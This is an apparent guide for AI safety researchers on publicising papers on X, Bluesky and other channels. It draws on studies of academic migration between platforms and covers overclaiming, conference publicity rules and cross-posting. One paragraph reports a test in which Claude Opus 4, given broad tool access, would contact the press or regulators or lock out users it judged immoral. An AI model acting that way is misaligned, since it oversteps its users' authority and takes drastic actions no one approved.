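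A cleaner option is to make a list, an X feature that gives a chosen set of accounts its own feed. A list of 50 people who work on related problems will run out of new posts fairly quickly, which makes it easier to stop reading.

### Overclaiming in a thread

A first post has room for little more than one striking claim, so researchers cut the claim's conditions first. In advice on writing papers, Nanda says that stronger statements are more interesting but need better evidence, and tells researchers to "resist the temptation to overclaim for clicks". The temptation is stronger in a thread than in a paper, because no reviewer reads the thread before it goes out and likes arrive within minutes.

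Even an accurate thread can mislead if people share one post without the rest. In May 2025 Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a thread about tests of the company's Claude Opus 4 model. One post said that if the model thought a user was doing something seriously immoral, such as faking data in a drug trial, it would use its tools to contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out of their systems. Many people on X thought Anthropic had built a product that would report its customers. Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour had appeared only in tests that gave the model unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

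The missing condition would have fitted into the same sentence. Adding "in tests where we gave it free access to tools and told it to act boldly" makes the sentence clumsy, but any screenshot of the claim would then include the condition. Before posting, an author can show each post on its own to a colleague who hasn't read the paper and ask what they think it means. If the colleague misunderstands it, the post needs rewriting, even if the rest of the thread is accurate.

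### Publicity during peer review

The main machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers so that fame doesn't affect the scores. A reviewer who sees a popular thread about a paper can learn who wrote it and that hundreds of people already like it. This could help the author, but it defeats the purpose of anonymous review and is unfair to people with fewer followers.

Conferences have different rules about publicizing papers under review. In its 2024 call for papers, ICML let authors release preprints but strongly discouraged them from advertising those preprints on social media during review. It also forbade them to identify the work publicly as an ICML submission. NeurIPS, another leading conference, was more relaxed that year. It did not reject papers for having appeared under their authors' names on a preprint server or social media, but authors were not supposed to state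 in public versions that the work was under review at NeurIPS.

Conference rules on publicity can change from year to year, so authors need to read the current call for papers before they schedule a thread. Where a conference discourages publicity, the safest course is to release the preprint quietly, send it to a few people who would find it useful, and post the thread after the decision. At ICML in 2024 that meant waiting about three months, which is long for this field but lets authors fix mistakes that the reviewers find.

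### Hostile and machine-written replies

Safety papers attract people who think the whole field is a fraud or a cover for regulation, and a post that reaches strangers will reach some of them. An author doesn't owe each one an answer. It is usually worth correcting a factual error once, in a calm reply that onlookers can read, but rarely worth replying to the same person a fifth time. Authors can also mute accounts and words, or restrict who can reply to a post. Restricting replies can shut out strangers with good questions, who may be the collaborators the author hoped to meet.

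Machine-written replies are another nuisance. A language model can produce a friendly summary of an abstract, or a plausible question about it, in seconds. Replies are therefore a less reliable sign of who is interested, and an author who answers all of them can lose an afternoon to bots. A quick look at someone's profile and past work filters out many of these. If the exchange still looks promising, the author can propose a short call, which a collaboration would have to start with anyway and which will usually show whether the interest is real.

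## Has the research audience moved from X to Bluesky or elsewhere?

Many academics have opened accounts on Bluesky, a social network much like X, but most kept their X accounts. Computer scientists and engineers were a little less likely to join than academics in general. In 2026, people who work on AI still do much of their public talking on X. The evidence for this comes mostly from journalists, since nobody seems to have counted where AI safety researchers post.

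### How Bluesky differs from X

Bluesky began as an invitation-only service in 2023 and opened to the public in February 2024. By March 2026, it reported more than 43 million users.

X users choose between X's two feeds or make lists. On Bluesky, anyone can write a feed that chooses and orders posts, and share it with everyone else. The programmer Simon Willison describes one such feed that has about 72,000 users and runs on a gaming PC in its creator's living room. It finds people who like the same posts as the reader and shows what else they liked. Another project, *Paper Skygest* (2026), offers personalised recommendations of academic papers.

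In June 2024 Bluesky added starter packs, lists of accounts and feeds that any user can put together. A newcomer can follow everyone in a pack at once instead of searching for people one by one.

Bluesky also treats links differently from X, or at least did when X was discouraging them. Axios' *Musk says X discourages links in posts* (October 2023) quoted Elon Musk's advice to post long pieces on X itself. A year later, Bluesky (2024) wrote in a promotional post that "we don't demote links". The post quoted *Boston Globe* and *Guardian* staff who were pleased with their traffic from Bluesky, but they compared it with traffic from Meta's Threads, not from X.

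The difference may since have shrunk. In July 2026, Musk said that X hadn't penalised links for over a year (PPC Land, 2026). Steven Adler, an AI safety researcher, replied that indirect pressures on posts with links might still exist. For example, people who click a link leave X and so are less likely to like or repost the post. An April 2026 Nieman Lab analysis, described in MediaCat's *Why Catturd beats the New York Times on X*, found that large publishers that relied heavily on links got less engagement. That fits Adler's suggestion, but those publishers may also write duller posts.

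### How many academics moved

Academics started leaving after Musk bought the company in October 2022. Many believed that changes to the algorithm favoured right-wing and paid-for posts, according to Times Higher Education's *Has Academic Twitter found its voice again?* (2026). Andy Tattersall, a research communications consultant, found that more than half of UK universities no longer actively use X, including some with over 100,000 followers. Another wave left after the US election of November 2024. Hays (2024) reported in *People are fleeing Elon Musk's X for Threads and Bluesky* that many of them cited Musk's support for Donald Trump.

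Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of the move, *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*. They searched for 276,431 academics from X among 16.7 million Bluesky accounts that existed by December 2024. Only 53% of the people they matched used the same username on both sites, so they trained a language model to compare names and profiles.

The study counted academics as having moved if they opened a Bluesky account. By this measure, 18% moved, or 27% of those who had used X at all since the start of 2024. Arts and humanities had the highest rate, at 31.3%, followed by social sciences at 26.8%. Engineering and computer science, which the study grouped together, had a rate of 15.7%, close to those of physical sciences (14.6%) and medicine and health (13.3%).

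Few academics had left X for Bluesky by early 2025. About 18 in every 100 had joined Bluesky. Of those who joined, 18.6% had deleted their X accounts and another 17.9% were inactive on X, which comes to six or seven of the 18. Among the 82 who didn't join, more than 30 had also deleted their accounts or stopped posting. Most of the academics who were no longer active on X had therefore not joined Bluesky, although some of them had probably stopped posting long before Bluesky existed, and some may still read X.

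Quelle and colleagues also asked whether academics joined Bluesky because their contacts did. Two colleagues who join in the same week may have influenced each other, or they may have similar politics and have read the same news. A court order suspending X in Brazil on 30 August 2024 helped to separate these explanations. Brazilian academics rushed to Bluesky, while academics in other countries could still use X. Before the ban, academics outside Brazil who followed many Brazilians had been joining Bluesky at similar rates to those who followed none. Afterwards, those who followed at least four Brazilians became about 7% more likely to join than those who followed none, and two-thirds of the increase came in the first week.

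For the second method, which covered the whole period, Quelle and colleagues paired academics with similar networks and habits, only one of whom had a contact who had just joined Bluesky. A person's chance of joining roughly doubled the day after a contact joined, and was almost back to normal within a week. Without the pairing, contacts would have seemed far more influential, because similarity between people accounted for 62% of the apparent effect of one contact joining and 93% of the apparent effect of three or more.

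Quelle and colleagues estimate that a single contact was enough to prompt 64% of moves to Bluesky, and that only 4% needed encouragement from several contacts. They attribute this to how easy it was to try Bluesky without giving up X. Both percentages come from a classifier trained on simulated migrations, so they depend more on assumptions than the Brazilian result does.

For AI safety, the study has two large gaps. It mostly covers established, full-time academics, so it leaves out many students, independent researchers and employees of AI companies, and its record of who joined Bluesky stops in December 2024. Surprisingly, academics who had posted about AI were more likely to join Bluesky than otherwise similar academics who hadn't. But the analysis recorded only whether people discussed AI, so a historian who posted about disliking chatbots would count the same as a researcher who trains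 them.

Mentions of papers changed faster than accounts did. *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (Arroyo-Machado, Robinson-Garcia and Torres-Salinas, 2025) followed 14,497 papers in seven journals from January 2024 to March 2025. On average, 133 accounts on X and 28 on Bluesky mentioned each *Nature* paper. Weekly Bluesky mentions of *Nature* papers jumped from 440 in early November 2024 to 1,412 by mid-month, and stayed high. For two library and information science journals, more accounts mentioned papers on Bluesky than on X after October 2024.

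None of the seven journals is in machine learning, and the two where Bluesky was ahead published only 255 of the papers. X had also become harder to track since the takeover, which could make Bluesky's share look larger than it was.

### Starting again with a starter pack

A researcher who joins Bluesky has to find colleagues again. In the study by Quelle and colleagues, academics who quickly followed their old contacts stayed longer. Following an additional 10% of available contacts on the first day was associated with 12.6% more active days later. More enthusiastic people probably follow more accounts on day one, so following contacts early may not cause the whole difference.

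Starter packs make this easier, if a good one exists. In *Who Belongs Together?*, Adleyba and Varol (2026) collected 273,524 packs, of which only about 1% had brought in five or more people. They studied those 2,718 packs using posts and follower lists from December 2025 to May 2026. Members of the same pack posted about more similar things than other accounts on the same broad topic did, and they followed each other back more often. So a pack on interpretability would probably be much more useful to an interpretability researcher than a general list of people in technology.

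Packs also included people their audience did not already follow. In the median pack, accounts that already followed at least five members followed only about 21% of the pack on average. Adleyba and Varol did not track newcomers over time, so they can't say whether packs lead to conversations or collaborations.

Being in a starter pack helps more directly with getting noticed. Adleyba and Varol cite earlier research by Balduf and colleagues, who compared similar accounts and found that those added to packs gained followers and became more active. In Adleyba and Varol's own study, nearly every curator had included their own account. A newcomer who can't find a pack for their subfield could make one as a polite way to introduce themselves to 30 people.

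### Where AI researchers post in 2026

Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (September 2026) described X as the place where people in AI announce models, papers and job moves, and argue about them. Its main example was Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned and explained his safety concerns in a thread whose opening post drew over 100 million views. An ordinary paper from a newcomer will get far fewer views, but Coxon evidently thought X was the place to reach colleagues, journalists and policymakers together.

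The journalist Casey Newton left X in protest at Musk's conduct, but about three years later, in October 2026, he announced a reluctant return in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026). He wrote that the AI community "simply refuses to move away from X, no matter how bad it gets" (also quoted in *Watching X*, Reece, 2026). Newton felt that he couldn't influence the debate on AI policy without being on X or the newsletter platform Substack. His judgement is more believable than that of someone who never left, because he had a strong professional reason to go where his readers were and disliked that they were on X.

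Siegler (2026), in *Twitter is Back. Shhh… Magic Dance!*, calls X's comeback "vibes-based" and says it isn't really a surge in usage.

Bluesky has become less active. In April 2026 the journalist James Ball posted figures showing that the number of people who liked something on Bluesky each day had fallen from 1.6 million to about 1.1 million in a year. Clownfish TV reports the figures in *Why is Bluesky such a toxic dumpster fire?*, a piece hostile to Bluesky. They cover all users, not just researchers.

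Hostility to AI is probably part of the reason AI researchers haven't settled on Bluesky. The technology writer Mike Masnick said that several people he knew had abandoned Bluesky for X because any mention of using AI agents at work brought them "hate and ridicule". Reece (2026), in *MacStories and X*, quotes the remark and worries that Bluesky is driving people back to X. Tangermann (2026), in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*, reported that when Bluesky released its own AI product in March 2026, most of its users seemed to hate it.

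These are anecdotes about people who use AI and a reaction to one product. Safety researchers might get a better reception for work on the harms AI causes than for a paper that relies on AI agents or takes future superhuman systems seriously.

Posts about science seem to get more response on Bluesky than on X. According to a news report quoted in Briefly's *Research posts on Bluesky are more original*, almost half of those on Bluesky received at least ten likes, while earlier research on X found between 4% and 7.5%. But nearly half of the Bluesky posts summarised a paper, whereas 92% of original X posts about life and earth sciences contained little content of their own, so a researcher who already writes good threads on X should not expect several times as many likes for publishing the same thread on Bluesky.

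*Differences in disciplinary concentration and linguistic complexity between scientific posts* (Atanasov, 2026) found smaller differences between 8,697 Bluesky posts and 348,900 X posts that mentioned science. The Bluesky posts were slightly longer and harder to read, and a classifier labelled 16.6% of them academic, compared with 12.7% on X. Atanasov thinks this suggests that scientists talk more to each other on Bluesky and more to the public on X, but he didn't measure who was reading the posts.

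### Other places to find readers

Safety researchers have several other ways to reach people, and these differ more in who reads them than in how many do.

| Channel | Main readers | Good for |
|---|---|---|
| X | AI researchers, journalists, people in AI policy | Announcing finished work to strangers |
| Bluesky | Academics, especially outside technical fields | Reaching people who left X |
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | People already interested in AI safety | Full explanations and detailed criticism |
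| Slack and Discord groups | Small groups with a shared subject | Feedback on unfinished work |
| Newsletters | People who want someone else to choose for them | Reaching researchers who avoid social media |
| LinkedIn | Professionals, many of them outside the field | Recruiting and career changes |

A LessWrong post can include the conditions that a thread leaves out, and readers can find it through search a year later. Slack and Discord groups have far fewer members, but one focused on a single research problem may include most of the potential collaborators. Editors choose what newsletters include, so an author's best move is to send the editor a short summary.

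LinkedIn reaches a different crowd. In *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post*, Jen, a former Google employee who works on effective altruism projects in San Francisco, describes a campaign she ran there in May 2026. She published a "Plea to the Laid-off", inviting technology workers who had lost their jobs to consider AI safety, and received 27 requests for calls within 24 hours. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, then gave her a small grant to advertise the post for 12 days.

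By 2 June the post had 118,000 impressions, and about 2,200 people had clicked through to her guide. The 27 calls came on the first day, after which she took down her booking calendar. The impressions kept accumulating, partly through paid promotion, so dividing the calls by the impressions would be misleading.

Only about 11 of the calls had taken place when she wrote her account, because some people cancelled or didn't turn up and others had booked later dates. Many callers wanted to know what AI safety was, though she had expected people who already knew the field and needed advice on their next step. People from content moderation often assumed it was an extension of their old work. She thought five of the callers were worth keeping in touch with. By July, at least five people had applied to BlueDot because of the post, and one mid-career manager had won a place on a security residency.

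That is a good result for one post, but the post was meant to recruit people into the field. A newcomer looking for someone to check a proof or share an experiment would have learned little from those calls. Jen had credibility as a former Google employee speaking to people in a similar position, and she offered them personal help, so her post was very different from a paper announcement.

### Why groups stay put, and what cross-posting adds

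Axios describes X as the place where the AI crowd gathers, although it cites figures showing that Threads had more daily mobile users in January 2026 (141.5 million, compared with 125 million for X). A researcher gains little from a large platform if their colleagues are somewhere else. *Why do people post on [bad platform] instead of [good platform]?* similarly argues that writers use short posts, even when a blog would be easier to read, because their friends and readers are there and because many find a short post less daunting to write.

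A group can stay on a platform that most of its members dislike because each member would lose readers by leaving alone. Suppose 100 people work on a problem, all of them on X, and 70 would rather be on Bluesky. The first to leave loses 99 potential readers and gains none. If all 70 left together, they could still read each other's posts, but none of them can be sure the others will follow.

Cross-posting, or publishing the same post on several platforms, lets people try a new one without that loss. The academics who kept both accounts were doing something similar, which Quelle and colleagues describe as insurance against trouble on X. For example, when Brazil banned X, anyone with followers only on X lost access to them overnight.

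Posting on Bluesky as well as X may add few readers. Only five or six in every hundred engineers and computer scientists were on Bluesky and no longer active on X, assuming those who joined Bluesky left X at the same rate as other academics who joined. A Bluesky post would have added roughly those people to the audience an author could already reach on X. This estimate is nearly two years old and leaves out industry researchers. Posting on Bluesky also takes little extra effort. Its limit is 300 characters, so an opening post written for X's old limit of 280 needs no editing, and scheduling tools such as Buffer can publish there. The link to the paper can go in the first Bluesky post if there is room.

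When someone cross-posts an announcement to X and Bluesky, the replies stay on separate sites. A question asked on Bluesky may be answered only on X, and the author has to check both. People also notice accounts that only broadcast. Someone who posts automatically to Bluesky and never reads the replies could miss a person who wants to work with them, so it makes sense to turn on reply notifications or put a contact address in the profile.
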